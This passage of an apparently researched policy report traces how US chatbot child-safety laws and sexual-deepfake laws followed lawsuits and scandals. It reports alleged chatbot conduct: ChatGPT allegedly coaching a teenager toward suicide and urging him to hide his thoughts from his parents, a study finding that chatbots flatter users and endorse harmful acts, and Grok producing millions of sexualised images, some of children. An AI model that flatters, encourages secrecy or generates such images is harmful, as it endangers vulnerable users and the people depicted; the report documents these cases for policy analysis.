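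The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry on 11 September 2025, ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test their chatbots and limit harm to children. Such orders collect information and do not accuse a company of breaking the law. California's Senate gave SB 243 its final approval the same day, so neither decision can have caused the other.

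Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September. Six weeks later its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, introduced the GUARD Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot providers to verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for making sexually explicit chatbot content available to children. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). In mid-June it was still awaiting a full Senate vote, and a companion bill had been introduced in the House. In late October, Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

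Congress had heard from the same families as California's legislature and had a bipartisan bill ready, yet it passed nothing in the following year. The deaths had put chatbots on the federal agenda, but the bill's sponsors still did not control the Senate's timetable, and the separate dispute over whether federal law should override state law continued.

### Newsom's veto of AB 1064

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the Assembly. It required chatbots offered to children to be "not foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour. Developers can make a harmful reply less likely, but it is very hard to show that no foreseeable conversation will produce one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) reproduces Newsom's veto message, in which he called the behaviour Bauer-Kahan wanted to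 prevent "abhorrent". He feared a total ban, and argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and that the state could not prepare them by taking it away. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored AB 1064, instead blamed the veto on industry lobbying in a statement titled *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. OpenAI and other technology companies had lobbied against the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Lobbying and a real drafting problem could both have contributed to the veto, and Newsom did not say in his message how much weight he gave to each.

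OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures in California, where citizens can put a proposed law or constitutional amendment to the voters if they collect enough signatures. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

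OpenAI and Common Sense Media had opposed each other only three months before their alliance. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, legislators and parents. At the time, OpenAI faced several lawsuits, including four that blamed ChatGPT for suicides. Padilla objected to writing chatbot rules into the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise. A critic quoted by LAist said later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, even if new dangers appeared. Bauer-Kahan welcomed the alliance but insisted that legislators still had their own job to do.

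### How Adam's Law came about

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described Padilla's next bill, SB 1119, and a matching Assembly bill as the product of meetings held in response to Newsom's veto. In April 2026, SB 1119's subject line was "Companion chatbots: children's safety". By the time the legislature passed it on 31 August, its authors were calling it Adam's Law.

The new bill kept much of AB 1064's list of harmful outputs but changed the legal standard. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or romantic role-play with a child, but they do not have to show that it is incapable of doing so. This change answered Newsom's objection and allowed companies to offer chatbots to teenagers while complying with the law. The law also requires risk assessments before release, default settings that only a parent can change, and independent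 audits like those legislators had dropped from SB 243 a year earlier.

*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied to shape the bill and that the talks occasionally became heated. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, dealt directly with the bill's three authors: Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, another Assembly Democrat. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". A year earlier, OpenAI had backed the idea of a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

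Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that any operator that excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties but must still determine its users' ages and publish how it does so. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18, but the exemption is only partial and is not specific to Anthropic.

Under the April text, an operator had to notify a parent within 12 hours if a child's linked account showed a substantial risk of serious harm. That changed during the talks. As Eichen and Leong read the final law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm may either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The right to sue also narrowed. The April text let a child who suffered actual harm sue over any violation, but the final law limits families to suing over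 certain duties, including crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

At least some of the narrowing came on the Friday before the vote, when legislators amended the bill to restrict when families could sue. That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom about the bill. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites Politico's reporting for both details. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week, and nothing published so far shows that Altman's attempt led to the amendment.

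OpenAI endorsed the bill on the day it passed. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) backed age checks, audits and limits on advertising, and praised legislators for trying to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory. Two weeks earlier, the company had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with many of the same protections, so parts of the law would require it to continue what it was already doing. That made the bill easier to support, though the audits and the families' right to sue go further than a company's own policy.

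The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Most of its requirements take effect in July 2027.

### What the Raine case added

Senator Steve Padilla's office stated as fact, when it announced the bill's passage, that Adam Raine died after "coaching by ChatGPT". His parents allege this, and OpenAI disputes it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had also presented an allegation from the case as fact, citing a newspaper report. Legislators can act on a risk before a verdict, and often should, but readers of these documents could easily think that a court had already decided the case.

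The law's main ideas predate his death. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 in February 2025, two months before he died and six months before his parents sued. Newsom's promise of a new bill also followed from the veto, and he would have been under pressure to keep it anyway, especially with a ballot measure in preparation. Even if the Raines had never sued, California would probably have considered a children's chatbot bill in 2026.

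If their case contributed anything, it was most likely the duty to involve parents. According to the committee, a chatbot had persuaded a 16-year-old to hide his suicidal thoughts from his parents, and the April text required companies to tell parents about that kind of danger. Even this link is uncertain, because parental controls were already common in social-media bills and the negotiators later made notice optional. The case probably also influenced OpenAI, which was defending itself against the bereaved parents and had a strong reason not to be seen fighting a bill named after their son. OpenAI went from opposing AB 1064 to urging Newsom to sign SB 1119, though no published source confirms that this was the reason.

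### The spread to other states

Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia introduced 464 bills, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by PYMNTS. This total is often a poor guide to chatbot law, because it includes bills on AI in fields such as health care and because most bills fail. California and New York have each enacted two chatbot laws, and Washington and Colorado each enacted one in 2026, for a total of at least six. The true number is probably higher, since narrower laws on matters such as disclosure or AI therapy may also count.

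Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, said, "Lives are being lost, so we have to act." She added that a national law would be better but the state could not wait. The law's provisions on disclosure and sexual content resemble California's. Washington may have copied them, or both legislatures may have been responding to the same national news.

New York's second law, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes further than its first. Levy reports that it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18. The chatbot may not, for example, suggest that it is a real person with emotions, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue companies that break the law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary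 friendliness becomes illegal.

The law appears to be bill S 9051, which passed the Assembly 137 to 0 and the Senate 60 to 0 in June, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The article traces the law to a year of complaints by families and attorneys general, including a Pennsylvania suit over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. It does not single out a death. Hochul signed the bill in the last week of her re-election campaign, when a child-safety law with no votes against it carried little political risk.

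The table gives the number of days between each of the two best-known lawsuits and each of these laws.

| Law | Signed | Days after Garcia sued | Days after the Raines sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first companion law | 9 May 2025 | 199 | Signed before the suit |
| California, SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 356 | 48 |
| California, Adam's Law | 10 September 2026 | 688 | 380 |
| New York, second companion law | 28 October 2026 | 736 | 428 |

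SB 243 came 356 days after Garcia's suit and Adam's Law 380 days after the Raines'. The intervals are similar mostly because of California's legislative calendar. The legislature usually starts work in January and finishes in late summer, and the governor decides on the last bills by the autumn. Garcia sued after the 2024 session had ended, and the Raines sued when the 2025 session was nearly over. Both times, an ordinary new bill had to wait until the next year, so about 12 months was close to the fastest possible response. New York was quicker the first time because Hochul could use the budget, which has to pass every spring.

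### States as plaintiffs

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging among other things that the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT for advice beforehand. Eight more states sued the company on 14 October, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults in violation of state consumer-protection laws. One activist quoted by Levy called this the most significant action that states had ever coordinated against an AI company. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026).

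The states' claims are allegations too. If the states win, attorneys general elsewhere could bring the same case under their own consumer-protection laws. If they lose, legislators will have a stronger argument that those laws are not enough.

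## From sexual deepfakes to takedown laws and bans

Legislators had figures on sexual deepfakes years before most of them could name a victim. In October 2019 Deeptrace, a cybersecurity firm in Amsterdam, published a survey of deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as pornographic. The pornographic videos had drawn more than 134 million views, and most put the faces of famous women onto nude footage, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019). Tech Brew (2019) reported that Deeptrace had found 7,964 deepfakes in December 2018 and 14,678 the following July. Some sellers charged as little as $3 for a deepfake video, and one service asked buyers for 250 photographs of the person to be shown.

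Much of the public discussion overlooked sexual deepfakes. Henry Ajder, Deeptrace's head of research analysis, complained that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud", while pornographic deepfakes were already harming a lot of women (quoted in Tech Times, 2019). After reporting the figures, Tech Brew turned to experts' fears that deepfakes could become a "superweapon" for propaganda. When California passed its law on sexual deepfakes that autumn, it also banned deepfakes of political candidates within 60 days of an election. Congress did not follow California or Virginia.

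In 2019, the danger that experts forecast for elections got more attention than sexual deepfakes, which already had victims. Present harms therefore do not always push speculative ones aside. The harm from sexual deepfakes was well documented, but the public rarely saw it. More than 13,000 of the videos were on nine specialised pornography sites, where few people came across them by accident, and victims who spoke out risked sending more viewers to the images. There was also no single event for the evening news to report.

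### Bills without an event

Yvette Clarke, a House Democrat from New York, first proposed her DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in 2019. Yvette Clarke's office (2023) said it was originally meant to give victims of deepfake pornography a way to seek justice. When she revived it in September 2023, she warned of "a new era of disinformation warfare", and the bill's main requirement was a digital watermark on deepfakes of every kind. Its official summary listed national security before victims. The bill got no further than a House subcommittee on emergency management and technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB5586*.

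Joe Morelle, another New York Democrat, introduced a bill solely about sexual deepfakes on 20 December 2022, in the last days of that Congress. It died in committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9631* shows. On 5 May 2023 he introduced another version, which would have made sharing such images a federal crime and let victims sue. It had 58 cosponsors, only four of them Republicans, and ProPublica's *H.R.3106* lists no action after the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee.

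On 16 January 2024 Morelle promoted the bill again, this time with Francesca Mani, a student at Westfield High School in New Jersey whose classmates had made fake nudes of her and other girls. *Congressman Joe Morelle Takes Action to End AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2024), published by his office, quotes him saying, "Let's not wait for the next mass incident to make the news." The Swift images spread across X about a week later.

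The senators who responded to those images had no new evidence about how common the harm was. *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, a one-page summary of their bill (Durbin and Graham, 2024), cites Swift's case and then the same 96% figure, which had been public since 2019. The difference in January 2024 was that the victim was one of the most famous people in the world, and millions of people saw the images or heard about them in the same few days.

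### The Swift images and the DEFIANCE Act

On Thursday, 25 January 2024, X suspended the account behind the most widely seen post, according to *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act* (Sarnoff, 2024). On Friday the White House press secretary called the spread of the images "alarming". X also blocked all searches for Swift's name until Tuesday, 30 January. That day Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and two other senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act.

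House members already had bills they could tie to the story. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, had introduced the No AI FRAUD Act on 10 January to give people legal control over their own likeness and voice. She called Swift's case "a clear example of AI abuse", and her cosponsor Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said the bill would give victims like Swift a chance to fight back in court. Morelle's spokesperson hoped the news would "help spark momentum" for "our bill". Sarnoff thought this meant the No AI FRAUD Act, which Morelle also sponsored, but the spokesperson described a bill with criminal and civil penalties, which sounds much more like Morelle's own.

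PetaPixel's *Senators Introduce Bill Against Deepfake Porn After Taylor Swift AI Nudes* (2024) called the DEFIANCE Act a direct response to the images. The bill lets victims sue but creates no crime, although the article described it as criminalizing the spread of sexual deepfakes. A victim can sue anyone who knowingly made or shared such an image, requested and received one, or kept one intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly disregarded whether they did. Labelling the image as fake is no defence. In the current version, damages start at $150,000 and rise to $250,000 if the image is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page on a site that tracks politicians' positions. Victims have ten years to sue after learning of the image, and for a child that period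 starts no earlier than the 18th birthday.

The sponsors introduced the DEFIANCE Act five days after the fake images of Swift were posted, which is very fast for a federal bill. They could build on existing law, since Congress had created a right to sue over real intimate images in 2022 and the act extends that right to fake ones. They may also have begun drafting before anyone posted the images.

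Durbin first asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 12 June 2024. This procedure takes very little floor time, but a single senator can block it. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. She supported the bill's purpose but feared that it would expose online platforms to many lawsuits over content they did not know they were hosting. She preferred a bill by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), Durbin replied that "there is no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms".

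In his speech that day, Durbin, the bill's sponsor, spoke about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who led the bill in the House and had seen sexual deepfakes of herself. He also spoke about at least 22 students at a high school in his home state who had learned in March that they were in deepfakes too. He did not name Swift, whose case had prompted the bill less than five months earlier. Ocasio-Cortez's role also matches Kingdon's third kind of focusing event, a policymaker's own experience.

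The Senate passed the bill on 23 July, late in the evening after most senators had left, according to the Congressional Record (2024). Lummis or any other senator could have objected again, but none did. The House never voted on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Two schoolgirls and the Take It Down Act

The law that did pass began with girls who were unknown outside their schools. Mani learned about the fake nudes on 20 October 2023, and Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, made a similar discovery the same month. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) recounts that both girls tried to have the images removed and the boys responsible punished, but social media platforms and school boards were silent or indifferent. Mani's school told her that it could hold nobody accountable because no law existed. She recalled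 two years later that she had replied, "I will bring you a law."

Berry's mother contacted Senator Cruz, and his office drafted the Take It Down Act. It makes publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. Cruz held a hearing in Texas in June 2024, where both girls testified. He also phoned a Snapchat executive to ask the company to remove images from the app. The girls spent hours talking to congressional offices and reporters. Salazar and Dean, who had used the Swift story to promote another bill in January, led the House version.

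In December 2024 members of Congress included the act in a bipartisan spending deal. The deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged lawmakers to reject it. Chow does not report that either man objected to the deepfake provisions.

A month later Republicans controlled the Senate and Cruz became chair of its Commerce Committee, which gave him far more say over its agenda. His staff gathered support from advocacy groups and persuaded Meta and Snapchat to back the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025. A few weeks later the first lady, Melania Trump, appeared with Berry and Mani at an event in Washington, her first solo public appearance since returning to the White House. The House passed the bill on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

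The bill succeeded in February after failing in December, though there had been no new incident and the girls' stories and the bill's main idea were the same. Its sponsor, Ted Cruz, had become a committee chair and then gained an ally in the White House. His spokesperson told Chow that the hardest part of passing such bills is getting priority and floor time, and credited Melania Trump with securing both in the House.

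### The Grok images, day by day

A little over seven months after the signing, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexual deepfakes on a far larger scale than in any earlier case. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days from the end of December 2025, or about 190 a minute. The group also estimated that more than 23,000 of them showed children, as Mollenkamp reported in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill*. Governments reacted within days, and Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) recorded their responses in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

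- **2 January 2026:** The Paris prosecutors' office confirms that it will investigate, after complaints from French lawmakers.
- **3 January:** Reuters reports a "flood" of nearly nude images of real people, including minors. India's technology ministry sends X a formal notice and asks what it has done to stop them.
- **5 January:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands an explanation from X. A spokesperson for the European Commission calls the images illegal.
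- **8 January:** The Commission orders X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.
- **9 January:** Three Democratic US senators ask Apple and Google to enforce the terms of service of their app stores.
- **10 January:** Indonesia temporarily blocks Grok, the first country to do so.
- **11 January:** Malaysia restricts access to Grok until X puts effective safeguards in place.
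- **12 January:** Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X, which could end in a fine of millions of pounds or a ban.
- **13 January:** Malaysia announces legal action against X and xAI, the company behind Grok. The US Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act for a second time.
- **14 January:** Governor Newsom calls on California's attorney general to investigate xAI. X announces that Grok will no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.
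- **15 January:** Canada's privacy commissioner extends an existing investigation of X to cover xAI.

Apart from the Senate's vote, these actions all came from officials or the company, and the officials relied on existing laws. Malaysia's regulator cited a 1998 communications act, India's ministry cited a 2000 information technology act, and the European Commission cited its Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms. A country without such a law could have condemned X just as quickly but would have had little to threaten the company with. This somewhat supports the view that earlier legislation helps in later emergencies, although most of these laws had nothing to do with AI.

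X gave way and changed Grok 11 days after the Reuters report. Nobody outside the company can say which pressure mattered most, because the two blocks, Ofcom's investigation, Malaysia's legal threat and California's announcement all came within five days. Governments acted before they had good data. The estimate of 3 million images came out on 22 January, more than a week after X had changed Grok. In 2019, few officials had reacted even when researchers published a careful count. This time the images were appearing in public replies on a major social network, where any journalist or minister could see them.

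Officials disagreed about whom to blame. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, said the users who asked for the images were responsible, not X, and the *Irish Examiner* noted that this put him at odds with colleagues in government. Malaysia's regulator also focused on users at first, announcing that it would investigate individuals, but it turned to the companies within days. In the earlier cases, classmates made the images of Mani and Berry, and people used X only to share the images of Swift. This time the company's own software made the images and posted them, which raised the question of blame in a new form.

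No US federal regulator had officially responded by the middle of the month. The Justice Department did not name Grok but promised to prosecute people who make or possess AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Cruz posted that many of the images clearly violated the Take It Down Act and called for guardrails, but added that X's response had encouraged him.

### The DEFIANCE Act's second attempt

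Durbin and his cosponsors reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act in May 2025, around the time President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The bill then waited in committee for almost eight months. On 13 January 2026, Durbin told the Senate about Grok and asked for unanimous consent, and the Senate passed the bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) presented the vote as a response to the uproar over X.

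Durbin used the Grok scandal, the biggest involving deepfakes so far, to pass a bill that its sponsors had designed for individual wrongdoers. The senators did not change the text in response to Grok, but Durbin's description of it is hard to reconcile with his assurance to Lummis in 2024 that platforms would face no liability. He now complained that X had not stopped Grok from making the images and had not removed them, and said that under the bill "they can be sued for it". Nine days later Laurel Lee of Florida, the bill's lead Republican in the House, assured reporters that it was "not a cause of action against a tech company". Courts might eventually have to decide whether a company whose chatbot makes an image has "produced" it.

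That January, Ocasio-Cortez described "positive and encouraging conversations" with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and Lee expected the Judiciary Committee to consider the bill soon. In July the committee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, told Politico that it had no action planned, though he called the bill "very important". On 17 November the television personality Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote, as she had done ten months earlier. She has said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The House had still not voted as of 2 December, Semblen reports. If it does not vote before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to start again, as Fight for the Future has warned its supporters in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*.

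### Why one bill became law and the other did not

The two bills each had sponsors from both parties, sympathetic victims who were willing to speak in public, and the unanimous approval of the Senate. Mani campaigned for both. If the severity of the harm or the fame of the victims decided which bills become law, the DEFIANCE Act would have had at least as good a chance as the other bill, since deepfakes of Swift, Hilton and Ocasio-Cortez, and later those made with Grok, strengthened the case for it.

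Four people who worked closely on the bill told Politico that it was delayed because House Republican leaders did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible run for president in 2028, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez made much the same complaint a week later in an interview described in DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026). Lee, a Republican, said she had "growing concern" and that such a consideration should not prevent a vote, though she did not go as far as Ocasio-Cortez.

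This is plausible, but the evidence comes from people who want the bill to pass, most of them unnamed, and Jordan gave no reason for the delay. The House also failed to vote on the bill in 2024, when Republicans controlled it and the 2028 election was much further off. Dick Durbin's office blames House Republicans for that delay too, in *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*. Ocasio-Cortez's presidential prospects can hardly explain all of the delay, though a more general reluctance to help a prominent opponent might.

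Some of the difference comes from the bills themselves. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that works on AI, told Chow that technology companies accepted the Take It Down Act largely because it left alone Section 230, the part of a 1996 law that protects platforms from civil liability for what their users post. The act relies on the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. The DEFIANCE Act works through private lawsuits, so it was bound to worry platforms more, as Lummis's objection showed. Lee says that extensive work has since settled the questions about free speech and Section 230.

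Industry resistance does not seem to be holding the bill up now. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mozilla and the dating app Bumble have endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. Semblen has found no current member of Congress on record against the bill, but this means little because Semblen has clear statements from only eight. Other companies could be lobbying against it quietly, but no published account of the delay describes them doing so.

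The order in which the bills moved may also have mattered. After May 2025, House members who wanted to be seen acting on sexual deepfakes could point to a law that had passed the House with 409 votes. The DEFIANCE Act's sponsors argue, correctly, that removing an image does not compensate the victim, but it is harder to make the case for a second law than for a first. Other deepfake proposals are also competing for attention. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill requiring platforms to remove unauthorised likenesses in general, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

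The bills still differ most clearly in who wanted them passed. Cruz chaired a Senate committee, his party controlled both chambers, and the president's wife had taken up his cause. The DEFIANCE Act's best-known advocate in the House is a Democrat whom Republicans regard as a rival. The Washington Times (2026) suggested in January that Melania Trump could help pass the DEFIANCE Act as she had helped pass the Take It Down Act, but by December it had still not come to a vote.

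### How long each response took

The table counts days from the date each case began or became widely known. For the school cases, that is the day Mani learned of the images; for Swift, the day X suspended the main account; and for Grok, the day of the Reuters report.

| Starting point | Response | Type | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| School cases, 20 October 2023 | Take It Down Act signed | Statute | 577 |
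| Swift images, 25 January 2024 | DEFIANCE Act introduced | Bill | 5 |
| Swift images | Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act | One chamber | 180 |
| Swift images | DEFIANCE Act becomes law | Statute | Not law after 1,042 days |
| Grok images, 3 January 2026 | Indonesia blocks Grok | Executive action | 7 |
| Grok images | Malaysia restricts Grok | Executive action | 8 |
| Grok images | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | Executive action | 9 |
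| Grok images | Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act again | One chamber | 10 |
| Grok images | X restricts Grok | Company concession | 11 |

Regulators, companies and individual legislators can respond to an incident in about a week. The one federal statute took 19 months, much longer than California took to pass SB 243 after Garcia sued or Adam's Law after the Raines sued. Blocks and concessions are also easier to undo than a statute. Indonesia and Malaysia described their measures as temporary, and X could reverse its concessions with another announcement.

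The Take It Down Act came more than five and a half years after Deeptrace's survey. That interval is probably a better measure of how slowly Congress dealt with the harm than the shorter time from the school cases, which shows how quickly it responded to what happened to two girls.

### What the incidents caused

The Take It Down Act has the best evidence of a link to particular victims. Cruz's office wrote it after a call from Berry's mother, and its 48-hour deadline addresses the trouble both girls had getting images removed. But Morelle had proposed a criminal ban like the Act's ten months before anybody made the images of Mani, and New York State enacted its own in 2023. The election and the first lady better explain when the bill passed, but the girls' cases explain why it exists and why it includes the deadline, one of its central provisions.

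Swift's case clearly prompted the introduction of the DEFIANCE Act in January 2024. The sponsors named her in their summary, and the five-day interval makes another cause unlikely. The idea of suing over a sexual deepfake was older, since California had allowed such suits from 2019 and Morelle's bill would have allowed them nationally. The images of Swift also made the subject familiar to every member who later voted on the Take It Down Act, and may have influenced some of its 409 votes, though there is no way to count how many.

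Grok's influence on the DEFIANCE Act is the narrowest of the three. It probably determined the week of the Senate's second vote, but the Senate had already passed a version of the bill in 2024 without any such scandal and might well have done so again. It has had no visible effect in the House in almost eleven months. The incidents that reached the most people, the images of Swift and the millions of images Grok made, have therefore not yet produced a federal law. The existing federal law goes back to a phone call from a mother in Texas to a senator who later gained the power to move her bill.

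## How closely the laws fit the harms

The 48-hour deadline in the Take It Down Act addresses the problem Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry faced when they could not get anyone to remove fake nudes of them. It will help other victims only if they face a similar problem. Most people at risk are neither children, like those in the best-known chatbot cases, nor superstars, like the best-known deepfake victim.

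### What the numbers on chatbot use can show

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people.

The figure is evidence that people in distress go to ChatGPT for company or advice, not that ChatGPT made them worse. In 2023 about 1.4% of American adults told a federal survey that they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. OpenAI's tests of its own model are more useful for judging the laws. In deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, an updated model responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. The 9% failure rate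 can't be applied to the 1.2 million, because ordinary conversations are easier than the test ones, but a crisis protocol clearly does not work every time.

Surveys suggest that teenagers use general-purpose assistants more than companion apps. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, with 59% using ChatGPT and only 9% using Character.AI. The 72% in the companion survey mentioned earlier includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, found that about 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Most of them thought it had helped, though that doesn't show that their mental health improved.

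Experiments are better evidence of cause, but so far they have only tested effects much milder than suicide. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

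A second trial found a clear benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 210 adult participants a chatbot called Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by about half among Therabot users with depression, much more than in the waiting group. But the researchers had designed Therabot for treatment and monitored its conversations, and nobody monitors a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT in this way.

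Flattery is the harm with the best experimental evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a study by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human volunteers did. A single exchange with a flattering chatbot also made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. They trusted the chatbot more, too, which gives companies a reason to keep it flattering. These findings support the limits on flattery in the newest laws, although flattery may affect someone in a suicidal crisis differently from someone in a quarrel.

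### Whether the famous victims were typical

Setzer and Adam Raine were both under 18, as were the people at the centre of most of the hearings. Of the four people whose families sued OpenAI in November 2025 over their suicides, three were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Children account for a few percent of suicides in the United States, so a law that covers only children probably leaves out most of the people in OpenAI's 0.15%, though OpenAI did not break that figure down by age. Legislators still have good reasons to protect children first, since children are easier to manipulate and courts accept more restrictions on their behalf.

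The schoolgirls were more typical deepfake victims than Taylor Swift. Thorn, a child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one teenager in 17 reported that somebody had made a fake nude of them, and one in eight knew a victim. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that 2.2% reported being victims. Some victims may not know the images exist, so the true rates could be higher.

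The counts of sexualised images made by Grok include more than sexual deepfakes of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that there were 3 million such images after classifying a random sample of 20,000. It counted people in underwear or swimwear, and did not separate altered photographs of real people from images that Grok had invented. The New York Times arrived at a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Nobody has established how many of the images were sexual deepfakes of real people, or how many would be illegal under the Take It Down Act.

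### What SB 243 and Adam's Law require

The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) protects users of every age. Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless they have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and invitations.

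Anyone injured by a violation can sue, but the statute names no public enforcer. A violation may also be hard to prove, because the duty is to maintain a protocol. A company whose protocol missed one desperate message could argue that it had still obeyed the law.

These duties fit the two best-known cases unevenly. The protocol requires a crisis referral, which Megan Garcia says her son never received. But if ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help as often as OpenAI argues, referrals alone were not enough. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human also does little for a user who already knows that.

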